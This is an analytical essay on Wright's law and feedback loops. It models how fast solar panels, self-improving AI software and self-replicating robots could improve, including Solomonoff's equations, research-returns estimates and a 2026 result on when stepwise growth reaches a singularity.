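Solar panel costs fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while experience grew at 0.318, which gives a fitted exponent of 0.38. If half of that decline came from an exogenous trend, as in the wartime split, the true exponent would be 0.19 and the trend about 0.06 a year.

The two versions give the same results for the past, and for the future if experience keeps growing at the same rate, but they differ on what a government could gain by changing that rate. The table shows the cost after ten years, starting from $100.

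| Growth of experience over the ten years | All of the decline due to experience | Half due to experience |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $55 |
| At the past rate | $30 | $30 |
| At twice the past rate | $9 | $16 |

Doubling the growth rate still lowers the cost of solar panels a great deal, but they end up costing almost twice as much as the fitted curve implies. A single program that doubled the world's experience with panels would lower their cost by 12% instead of 23%. But waiting has a smaller downside than the curve implies, because panels would become cheaper even if nobody built any.

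This error can distort the results of models used to choose between energy technologies. In these models, each unit built today gets credit for the savings it brings to all later units. Nordhaus calculated this credit for various cases. With an exponent of 0.2, output growing at 10% a year and a discount rate of 5%, the credit is 39% of the unit's current cost. With an exponent of 0.1, it is 22%. Using the fitted exponent when only half of it is learning will therefore favor building too much of the technologies that seem to learn fastest, some of which may only have had a strong exogenous trend.

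The trend is exogenous only to a single product. Solar panels may get cheaper because of better machine tools or advances in electronics, which come from their own production and research. Gaining experience with one product faster leaves these outside sources of progress unchanged, so Lafond and colleagues recommend that governments support innovation more broadly as well as buy more of a promising technology.

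## When better performance produces more experience: models from 1985 to 2026

Computers can help with the research that improves them and their software, so better performance can make experience accumulate faster, which improves performance again. Under Wright's law, the exponent determines whether this loop leads to explosive progress. Solar panels, by contrast, do not make other panels. A cheaper panel may attract more orders, but buyers largely decide how fast the world gains experience with the technology.

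### Solomonoff's argument of 1985

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a loop of this kind in two equations. Solomonoff, who worked on the automation of inductive reasoning, assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every four years because of the work of a few thousand scientists and engineers. Once there were enough intelligent machines to match that whole community, research would go twice as fast and the doubling time would fall to two years. The equations are

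dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the research community, including machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on research machines. If R is 0.1, one year's spending at starting prices buys machines that can do a tenth of the human community's work. The constant A is 0.173, so x doubles every four years if c stays at 1.

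With any positive spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (Solving the equations again gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) Cutting spending by a factor of 100 delays the date by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million after 40 years. With spending of $10 million a year from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations would break down, but he still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

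Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which digital researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, without any spending on extra machines.

Both versions assume that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In Solomonoff's second equation, each doubling of x takes as much work as the original community could do in four years. If X is all the research done since the start, the equation gives x = e^(AX), which is Moore's law with research effort in place of time. Under Wright's law, each doubling of performance takes more work than the last. On a 20% curve, total experience must grow about 8.6-fold for each doubling.

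The history of chips contradicts the assumption of constant work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020) that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Moore's law stayed roughly on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers. Solomonoff knew that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and called the expectation that more would follow a "faith based on performance of the past."

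### Wright's law with fixed hardware

Now suppose that a fixed set of computers runs AI software whose only work is to improve that software. Performance P is the amount of research the computers do in a year, so the cost of a unit of research is proportional to 1/P. Under Wright's law, P is proportional to X^w, where X is all the research done so far. The computers add to X at a rate proportional to P, so

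dX/dt = k × X^w

The constant k depends on the amount of hardware. Each doubling of experience takes twice as much work as the one before, but the computers are 2^w times as fast, so it takes 2^(1−w) times as long. If w is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If w is 1, they all take the same time. If w is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite period.

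The exact solution for any w other than 1 is

X^(1−w) = X₀^(1−w) + (1 − w) × k × t

When w is below 1, the right-hand side grows steadily with time. Experience eventually grows as t^(1/(1−w)) and performance as t^(w/(1−w)), both of which are powers of time, so their percentage growth rates fall toward zero. When w is 1, experience is X₀e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. When w is above 1, the exponent on the left is negative and the right-hand side shrinks to zero at a finite date, when X becomes infinite. That date is

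T = 1 / ((w − 1) × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate of experience at the start. If g₀ is 0.30 a year, T is 6.7 years with an exponent of 1.5 and 67 years with an exponent of 1.05.

The loop is therefore explosive only if the learning rate is above 50%, meaning each doubling of experience cuts cost by more than half. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| Exponent (w) | Learning rate | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Performance gain |
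|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20% | 60% longer | 183 years | 9-fold |
| 0.85 | 45% | 11% longer | 17 years | 362-fold |
| 1 | 50% | Same length | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 65% | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 33,000-fold |

Feedback speeds up progress even when the exponent is small. Without it, ten doublings would take 1,023 years, because the computers would always work at their original speed. With an exponent of 0.32, which corresponds to an ordinary 20% curve, performance under feedback eventually grows as t^0.47, so doubling the time since the start raises it by only about 39%. This is slower than exponential growth. An exponent of 0.85, roughly that of transistors, gives t^5.67, so doubling the time multiplies performance by about 51. That is still slower than exponential growth in the long run, though the two would be hard to tell apart over a few doublings.

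Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, found the same threshold when asking whether an economy can keep growing while its total energy use falls. If w is below 1, the energy needed per unit of output falls more slowly than output grows, so learning alone cannot keep total energy use falling. In the closed loop, the scarce resource is computer time. If w is below 1, each doubling of experience uses more computer time than the last, so on fixed hardware each doubling takes longer.

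Pueyo takes an exponent of about 1/3 as typical and notes that Wright's figure for raw materials was only 0.0732. Most published exponents are below 1. Exceptions such as milk are slow-growing products, for which an exogenous trend can inflate the fitted exponent. That trend does not get stronger as the loop speeds up, so the high exponents for these products provide little evidence about whether a loop would be explosive.

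Growth can be singular with a learning rate of 20% if something outside the loop supplies the experience, for example along the path X = X₀ × T/(T − t). With fixed hardware, the loop would need an exponent of 2, or a 75% cut in cost with every doubling of experience, to generate that path itself.

### Adding hardware at a steady rate

AI developers have kept adding computers. If hardware grows at a continuous rate c, the loop becomes

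dX/dt = k × e^(ct) × X^w

On a steady path, the growth rate of experience, g, is the sum of the growth rates of hardware and performance. Performance grows at wg, so g = c + wg, and therefore

g = c / (1 − w)

growth rate of performance = wc / (1 − w)

If w is below 1, experience and performance both grow at constant rates, as in Moore's law, because the steady growth of hardware offsets the slowdown. Without feedback, experience would grow at c and performance at wc, so feedback multiplies the growth rate of performance by 1/(1 − w).

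Suppose hardware grows at 0.30 a year. With an exponent of 0.32, the loop raises the growth rate of performance from 0.096 to 0.141, or from about 10% to 15% a year. With an exponent of 0.85, the growth rate rises from 0.255 to 1.70, so performance multiplies by 5.5 each year instead of growing by 29%. Near the threshold, small errors in the exponent have large effects. The growth rate is 1.20 if the exponent is 0.80, and 2.70 if it is 0.90.

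The growth rate takes time to reach its new level. The table shows the growth rate of experience after the loop closes, assuming experience had been growing at 0.30 a year, the same rate as the hardware.

| Years since the loop closed | w = 0.32 | w = 0.85 | w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.56 | Infinite at year 6 |
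| Long run | 0.44 | 2.00 | – |

Growth speeds up at first in all three cases, including the two that settle into a steady exponential, so a few years of rising growth rates would not prove that the loop is explosive. With an exponent of 0.85, the growth rate is still rising after ten years.

Outside advances have much the same effect as extra hardware. If they improve performance at a rate h, the loop raises the total rate of improvement to h/(1 − w) when hardware is fixed and w is below 1. If w is above 1, growth becomes singular even with fixed hardware, but sooner if hardware grows. With w at 1.2 and experience initially growing at a rate of 0.30 per year, this takes about 17 years with fixed hardware and 6 years if hardware also grows at 0.30 per year.

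All of this assumes that hardware grows at a rate the AI cannot change. Machines that build more machines would remove that assumption.

### A thousandfold jump

Under Wright's law, a large one-time increase in experience gives a large one-time gain. AI doing far more research than humans have ever done would therefore not by itself make progress explosive, though people sometimes expect it to. A thousandfold rise in total experience is about ten doublings. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, ten doublings multiply cost by 0.8^10, or 0.107, which is about a ninefold cut. Another ninefold cut requires another thousandfold rise, to a million times the original total.

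Suppose that experience is growing at 0.30 a year when a company suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware and then stops adding more. Without feedback, total experience would be a thousand times as large after 3.3 years, and the next thousandfold rise would take about 3,300 years. With the closed loop, the first thousandfold rise takes about six months, but progress then slows and the second takes 57 years.

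Such a jump would have a much greater effect if the exponent were 0.85. The same thousandfold rise in experience would improve performance 355-fold and take 15 days. The next thousandfold rise would take about six weeks, and each one after that would take 2.8 times as long as the one before. By the definition used here, this is not explosive because the growth rate falls from the moment of the jump. But performance would improve more than 100,000-fold within two months if nothing else got in the way. The threshold at 1 separates different long-run paths, but it does not by itself show how much progress a loop can make before it slows down.

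### Jones's research equation as a form of Wright's law

Economists have a similar rule for research. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized economies contradicted the "scale effects" in many growth models, where more researchers mean permanently faster growth. Jones proposed a modified model, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write as

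(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the current amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as technology improves. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any one time. λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.

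Erdil and colleagues solve the equation by moving all the terms with A to one side. The result is

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × X

where X is the total of I^λ over the whole period. If λ is 1, this is simply cumulative research. Once X is large enough for the first term not to matter, A is proportional to X^(1/β). This is Wright's law with cumulative research as experience and an exponent of 1/β. The first term plays the same part as production from before the start of a cost record.

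Solomonoff's second equation is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1. In that case, ideas never get harder to find, and technology grows exponentially with cumulative research rather than as a power of it.

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. When research and technology both grow exponentially, r is also the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research. Sahal's relation for products, w = m/g, has the same form. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cautions that the ratio of growth rates equals r exactly only on a path of steady growth, which a strong feedback loop would disrupt.

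To close the loop, let A be the efficiency of AI software and let AI do all the research on fixed hardware C. The amount of research is then C × A. Since X accumulates at the rate (CA)^λ and A is proportional to X^(1/β),

dX/dt = k × X^(λ/β) = k × X^r

This is the fixed-hardware loop with r in place of w, so growth is explosive if r is above 1. A Wright exponent above 1 does not guarantee explosive growth if parallel research is inefficient. With β at 0.8 and λ at 0.6, the Wright exponent on cumulative research is 1.25, but r is only 0.75, so the loop slows down.

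### Bottlenecks and limits

AI research also needs experiments, which take computing power. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore make research effort proportional to

(cognitive labor)^α × (computing power for experiments)^(1−α)

They hold computing power constant and let cognitive labor grow in proportion to the quality of the software. The returns to research are then r = λα/β, and each doubling of software quality takes 2^(λα(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter only if r is above 1, which is harder to reach than when cognitive labor is the only input (α = 1). If λ is 1 and β is 0.6, r is 1.67 when cognitive labor is the only input, but 0.83 when α is 0.5, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

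Experience now increases with only half as large a power of performance, so the exponent in Wright's law must be above 2 instead of above 1. Cost would then have to fall by more than 75% with each doubling of experience. The formula also assumes that more cognitive labor can always partly make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If it can't, computing power will eventually limit progress more than the formula implies.

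Work that only people can do can also hold back the loop. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the human share of research shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) as AI capability, A, grows. If people and AI are poor substitutes, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, total research capacity cannot grow faster than A^(μ/(1−σ)) in the long run. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the human share falls by a tenth with each doubling of capability, μ is 0.152 and research capacity eventually rises by at most 23% per doubling, however fast the AI part improves. In this example, growth would keep accelerating only if β were below about 0.3.

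Software must also have some maximum efficiency. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from r each time software quality doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They guess that the ceiling is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. If the ceiling is 10 factors of ten above it, or about 33 doublings, and r starts at 1.2, their median estimate for AI, then each doubling lowers r by 0.036. r falls below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress accelerates until software is about 46 times as efficient as at the start, then slows over the remaining 28 doublings. They call this assumption about how r declines very specific and say it could be too aggressive or too conservative.

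### Which experience counts

Whether a technology's exponent is above the threshold can depend on how experience is measured. For chips, the exponent is about 0.85 if experience is measured by the number of transistors made, and about 5 if it is measured by research effort.

The higher figure comes from the working paper by Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity, the yearly progress per unit of research effort, fell by about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014. Chips kept improving at about 35% a year, so research effort must have grown by about 7% a year to offset the decline. Assuming that λ is 1, they estimated β as 7/35, or 0.2. The exponent is 1/β, and the table gives it for several of their cases.

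| Area | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Exponent (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 (two measures of research) | 9.9% or 6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 | 0.14 or 0.22 |
| Sales of US listed companies, three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole because the chip industry increased its research so quickly. The decline for each doubling of performance was small, which is why chips have by far the smallest β in the table.

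The exponents 0.85 and 5 differ mainly because cumulative transistor production grew about eight times as fast as research effort, and faster growth in experience means a lower exponent for the same progress. They also use slightly different measures of progress, with 0.85 based on the cost of a transistor and 5 on chip density.

A forecast should measure the kind of experience that the loop accelerates. If better chips only made factories produce transistors faster, the relevant exponent would be 0.85 and progress would not be explosive. If better chips produced proportionally more chip research, which is close to the loop Solomonoff imagined, the exponent would be 5, far above the threshold for explosive progress. Adding a β of 0.2 to Solomonoff's equations, with R at 0.1, moves the infinite point only from about 11 years to about 15. The equations still give a finite date for any β below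 1, but not for the economy-wide figure of 3.4.

The exponent of 5 may be too high, however. Research effort on chips grew only 7% a year, so an exogenous trend would inflate the estimate a great deal. If half of the 35% yearly improvement came from sources other than the research that Bloom and colleagues counted, the true exponent would be 2.5. It would fall below 1 only if more than 80% came from other sources. But better chips may raise research output less than proportionally. If doubling chip density raised research output by only 10%, for example, an exponent of 5 would not be enough.

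Choosing the input is even harder for software. In computer chess, for example, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts small, which lowers the estimated returns. They also found that often no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that research had no effect, in which case the data can't show which measure is right.

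Whether computing power counts as research effort can matter just as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines the growth of research effort as an average of the growth rates of human labor, computing for experiments and computing for running AI, weighted by spending on each. Suppose software efficiency grows at 0.9 a year, labor at 0.2 and both kinds of computing at 1.0. The returns to research are 4.5 if only labor counts and 0.9 if only computing does. If half the spending goes on labor, research effort grows at 0.6 and the returns are 1.5. The same record of progress can therefore put AI above or below the threshold, depending on what counts as research effort.

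## Machines that build machines, and the delay in each round: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Progress in AI software running on a fixed set of computers is explosive only if the experience exponent is above 1. The threshold is much lower for robots that build robots, since each doubling of experience also doubles the number of workers. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) used experience curves to estimate how quickly such growth could speed up. They called it a rough research note and asked for feedback. Readers replied at length, and many of their objections were about how long it takes to build things. A paper of August 2026 showed that whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date depends on such delays.

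### Why any positive exponent is enough

Let N be the number of robots, and suppose that robots do all the work of making more robots. If the technology never changes, twice as many robots build twice as many new ones each year. N then grows exponentially without any learning, like a colony of bacteria.

Now add Wright's law. The cost of a robot, measured in robot labor, falls as N^(−w), so each robot builds new ones at a rate proportional to N^w. (This treats the number of working robots as the total ever made, which is accurate if few have worn out.) The growth of the whole population is

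dN/dt = k × N × N^w = k × N^(1+w)

On fixed hardware, each doubling took 2^(1−w) times as long as the one before. Here twice as many robots share the work, so each doubling takes 2^(−w) times as long as the one before. That ratio is less than 1 for any positive w, however small, so growth is super-exponential.

The factor 2^(−w) is also the fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling. With a 20% learning rate, each doubling of the robot population therefore takes 80% as long as the last. If the first takes one year, the infinite series of doublings takes 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 years. In general, the model's robot population becomes infinite after a time equal to the length of the first doubling divided by the learning rate.

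The exact solution is

N^(−w) = N₀^(−w) − w × k × t

The right-hand side reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, at

T = 1 / (w × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Suppose w is 1/3 and robots are at first multiplying at a rate that would double them in one year, so that g₀ is 0.693. T is then 4.3 years. The first doubling takes only 0.89 years, because growth is already speeding up. If it took a full year, T would be 4.8 years.

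With a smaller exponent, the model still reaches infinity, but later. With an exponent of 0.0732, Wright's figure for raw materials, it takes about 20 years.

Reinvesting less would have a similar effect. *The Industrial Explosion* assumes that all output goes into making more robots and factories, as one of its authors acknowledged in the discussion under it. Today people consume about 80% of output and reinvest 20%. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long, and the 4.3 years would become about 22.

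If part of a robot's cost never fell, growth would eventually become exponential rather than super-exponential. If that part were half of the initial cost, the total cost could fall by at most half, so the growth rate could at most double, and the doubling time would settle at six months. If the slow part does get cheaper, even with an exponent of 0.05, growth remains super-exponential, but that part determines the pace in the long run. Davidson and Hadshar call this a large uncertainty because their calculation covers robots but leaves out the factories, machines and infrastructure that robots need.

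### How long the first doubling might take

Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work in stages. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and giving advice in real time. They guess this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. The number of people limits this gain, so it would happen only once. Growth could feed on itself only once robots did all the physical work, including building robots and factories. Eventually, much smaller machines might do the building, because small things reproduce faster.

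Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial doubling time for fully automated factories with today's physical technology in two ways. One estimate compares factories' output with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital they used, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to their capital. If the new capital went to work immediately, doubling would take about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar think that better management by AI could cut the two years by a factor of two to four, but that the need to build factories quickly would lengthen the time. They settle on a year or less.

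The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker might earn $240,000 a year. It costs about $100,000 to make, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is only possible if the maker can use existing factories. With growth that fast, nearly all the factories would have to be new, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. After allowing for this and for cheaper design and management, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year or less, though they give this method less weight. For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double.

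Several readers thought the figure too optimistic. One pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect as much energy as its manufacture uses. A solar-powered factory has to supply the energy for its successor's panels, so it can't copy itself faster than that. For wind turbines, the limit is about half a year. Another reader replied that the solar limit applies to current panels, not to solar energy in general, since duckweed, a small water plant, doubles within days on sunlight alone.

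### The experience curves for robots

If making a robot takes half as much robot labor, the robots' growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar therefore wanted to know how many times production must double before this labor halves. They found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures from other fields, mostly from Nagy and colleagues' data and Bloom and colleagues' study of research productivity. The exponent in the table is 1 divided by the number of doublings.

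| Field | Doublings needed to halve cost | Exponent (w) | Measure of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Output |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 1 | Output |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Output |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Output |
| Whole economy | 3 | 0.33 | Research |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Research |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | Research |
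| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 | 1 | Output |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They treat chips as an outlier.

The table mixes two kinds of exponent. A reader noticed that a figure of 0.2 would mean a 97% cut in cost for every doubling of transistor production, far more than anyone has observed. That figure is based on research effort. Based on output, the exponent for transistors is about 0.85, so cost halves with every 1.2 doublings of production, which is within the normal range for hardware.

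In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar defend using the research figures by assuming that total research on robots will double whenever the number of robots does, because more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. If total research instead grew only as the square root of the number of robots, an exponent of 1/3 on research would become 1/6 on robots, and the model would take twice as long to reach infinity. If AI systems did vast amounts of research before many robots existed, the early gains would come sooner and would not depend on the number of robots.

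The next table applies the estimate of one to five doublings to a starting population of 100,000 robots whose initial growth rate would double it in a year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Exponent (w) | Years until the model reaches infinity | Robots when the doubling time is one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 million |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.3 | 14 billion |
| 5 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 38 trillion |

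### Energy, flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots before materials do. If robots ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. If the number of robots has to double five times for each doubling of the growth rate, the doubling time at that limit would be a few days. If it has to double three times, the doubling time would be a few hours, and if only once, less than a second.

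A doubling time of less than a second is a sign that the curve is being extrapolated far beyond what it can describe. A billionfold increase is 30 doublings, while the long price record for solar panels covers about 21. Robots have no such record. Davidson and Hadshar use the calculation only to argue that experience curves allow very short doubling times before energy runs out.

Davidson and Hadshar based their maximum speed for robot doublings on biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to be instructed to build anything else. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days. Rats, which they offered as a more cautious comparison, need about six weeks. They concluded that "days or weeks" was a reasonable upper bound on the speed.

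A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, and noted that the cheetah's speed doesn't limit the speed of vehicles. One of the authors agreed that it was wrong to call the flies' doubling rate an "upper bound". Machines might double faster than flies, or more slowly if something as simple as a fly could not rebuild a whole economy.

Animals may also be a poor guide to how fast machines could build more machines, because animals get their materials from food. According to another reader, an animal uses about 1 megajoule per kilogram to build its body from compounds that other organisms have already made, whereas making industrial equipment from ore takes about 100. That equipment typically handles between 1 and 10 watts of power per kilogram. At 10 watts, it would take about four months to process the energy needed to replace itself, and at 1 watt about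 three years. Designers have not tried to minimize this time, so it could fall a long way. But if it has a minimum, growth can't remain super-exponential, because experience can't shorten the doubling time below that minimum.

The authors doubt that raw materials will be a barrier, because shortages have never capped the growth of world output. A reader replied that output has grown by only four or five factors of ten in the past ten thousand years, so a shortage would be surprising within the next factor of ten but not particularly surprising within the next three.

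### A steeper curve or a single shift

All these exponents come from human engineers and workers. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, should have a larger exponent because it would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice. One of its authors disagreed. They argued that a superintelligence that learns ten times as much from every unit would get a one-time gain and then follow the same curve as before. For example, if human engineers would reach a doubling time of one month with 100 billion robots, a superintelligence would reach it with 10 billion.

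The algebra supports the author's claim. If every unit counts as ten, Wright's law becomes

C = C₁ × (10X)^(−w) = 10^(−w) × C₁ × X^(−w)

The factor 10^(−w) is constant. When w is 1/3, it lowers the cost by 54% at every level of output, and each further doubling of output still cuts the cost by 21%.

In practice the shift would be gradual, because the superintelligence would learn more only from the units built after it took over. Suppose each new unit provides as much experience as ten old ones. The first doubling of cumulative output then raises effective experience 11-fold and cuts cost by 55%. The next three doublings cut it by 29%, 24% and 22%. A one-time shift would therefore look like a steeper curve for several doublings, so early data would not settle the dispute.

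The commenter replied with a thought experiment in which wealthy parents paid ordinary ten-year-olds to build robots. On the author's view, the children would need to build perhaps ten times as many robots as professional engineers to make theirs just as good and just as cheap. The commenter found this hard to believe, and also predicted that car companies would have learning curves with somewhat different slopes.

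The author expected the children to stop improving early, or never to make a working robot. Differences between car companies could be temporary, reflecting different starting points or different amounts learned from each car. The author's main objection to a permanently steeper curve was that the advantage would keep growing, which the author saw no reason to expect. If humans have an exponent of 1/3 and a superintelligence has 1/2, the superintelligence needs 100 times the original experience to cut cost to a tenth, and humans need 1,000 times. To cut cost to a thousandth, the superintelligence needs a million times the original experience and humans need a billion, so its advantage grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000.

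The commenter thought the idea of a plateau already answered this objection. Once one group has stopped improving, no amount of extra production lets it catch up, so the ratio grows without limit. The commenter's example was firewood, whose price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years despite an enormous rise in production, until machines arrived. Good methods can also replace trial and error almost entirely. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds the required weight on their first attempt, while an ancient culture might have failed a thousand times first. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a step to remove it, which traditional cooks might have taken thousands of years to discover.

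The author accepted much of this. Curves probably flatten near the limits of a given technology, until research opens up a new one. Humans might then hit a ceiling that a superintelligence would pass, though both would follow the same curve up to that point. The author also granted that better methods could give an advantage of perhaps 10,000 to one, which might arrive gradually and look like a steeper slope. Whether the slope actually differs depends on why returns diminish. Everyone faces the same slope if technology gets harder to improve because each step needs more work, but if the reason is that people get worse at improving it as it becomes more complicated, a superintelligence might not have the same difficulty.

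Neither side had data on this, and how much the answer matters depends on the loop. For robots that build robots, any positive exponent gives super-exponential growth, so the answer affects only how soon the model reaches infinity. Learning ten times as much per unit would cut that time from 4.3 years to 2.0, while raising the exponent from 1/3 to 1/2 would cut it to 2.9, so the tenfold shift matters more. For software on fixed hardware, where progress is explosive only if the exponent is above 1, the exponent can matter more. At an exponent of 0.85, a tenfold shift makes progress about seven times as fast, but it still slows down, while raising the exponent to 1.1 makes it explosive.

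### When each round takes time

Another reader argued that the time needed to open mines would slow the growth in the number of robots. Finding and assessing a deposit takes more than a decade, and planning and construction take several years more. One of the authors replied that a mine that takes three years to build does not limit the doubling time to three years. If the number of robots doubles every year, they can start enough mines to have eight times as many mines at the end of each three-year cycle. The robots would have to devote more of their labor to mining, but mines are cheap compared with other industrial equipment.

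This reply distinguishes two measures of speed. The generation time is how long one round of a feedback loop takes, here three years. The doubling time is the generation time divided by the number of doublings in each round, so three doublings per round give a doubling time of one year.

Forethought's paper of August 2026 shows why the distinction matters. The equation for robots is continuous, which means that every new machine starts making others the instant it exists. Real feedback comes in steps. Developers have to train an AI model before it can help to build its successor, and a robot factory produces nothing until it is finished. If A is capability and f(A) is the gain from one round, then

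A(after the next round) = A + f(A)

If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date, however large the gains become.

If f(A) is A² and A starts at 2, A reaches infinity after half a year under the continuous equation dA/dt = A². With one round a year, A is 6 after the first year, 42 after the second, 1,806 after the third and about 3.3 million after the fourth. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never reaches infinity.

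We can make the same change to the robot model, using an exponent of 1/3 and an initial growth rate that would double the population in a year. In the delayed version in the table, new robots start work only at the end of each three-month round. Both columns show the number of robots relative to the starting number.

| End of year | No delay | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
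| 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 2,300 | 81 |
| 5 | Infinite at 4.3 years | 1,400 |
| 6 | – | About 700,000 |

The delay makes little difference for the first two years. By the fourth year, it has reduced the number of robots by a factor of almost 30, and it prevents the singularity that would otherwise occur at 4.3 years. But the robot population still grows super-exponentially, and after six years it is growing more than eightfold every three months.

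A fixed delay therefore does not change the thresholds for explosive growth, which remain at an exponent of 1 for software on fixed hardware and 0 for machines that build machines. Above these thresholds, growth with the delay keeps speeding up indefinitely but no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

Continuous equations can also produce this intermediate kind of growth, but only in a narrow range. If A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upward, which adds up the time needed for each small gain. If f(A) is A^(1+w), the integral is finite for any positive w. If f(A) is A × log A, the integral is infinite and growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. This could happen if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they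 learned a little from one another. This learning effect is much weaker than under Wright's law. When the number of robots rises from 100,000 to 100 trillion, its logarithm rises 2.8-fold, while its cube root rises 1,000-fold.

Economic models of AI progress usually assume a power of A, under which all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity. Forethought argues that this assumption leaves out an important class of outcomes. If rounds have a minimum length, one should normally expect super-exponential growth without a singularity.

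### Two conditions for reaching infinity

Rounds may also get shorter as capability improves. The paper's theorem covers this case. Growth in steps reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets both of these conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time, so that infinitely many rounds fit into it. Rounds that each take half as long as the last meet this condition.
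- **The boundlessness condition.** Capability eventually passes every finite level if there are enough rounds. The gains may shrink, but they must not add up to a finite total.

Each condition is necessary, no matter how far the other is exceeded. If the first fails, only finitely many rounds happen by any date, and if the second fails, capability stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

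Forethought gives two examples. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one round, 8 after two and 2,048 after three. After four rounds, or just over two years, it has more than 600 digits. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... years, is infinite, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite and A still grows without limit, so this process does reach infinity.

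But the second process takes about 101 years to do so, and after 50 years A has risen by only 69. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to its speed over any period people care about. The theorem classifies processes by what they would do after infinitely many rounds, and a real process stops after finitely many.

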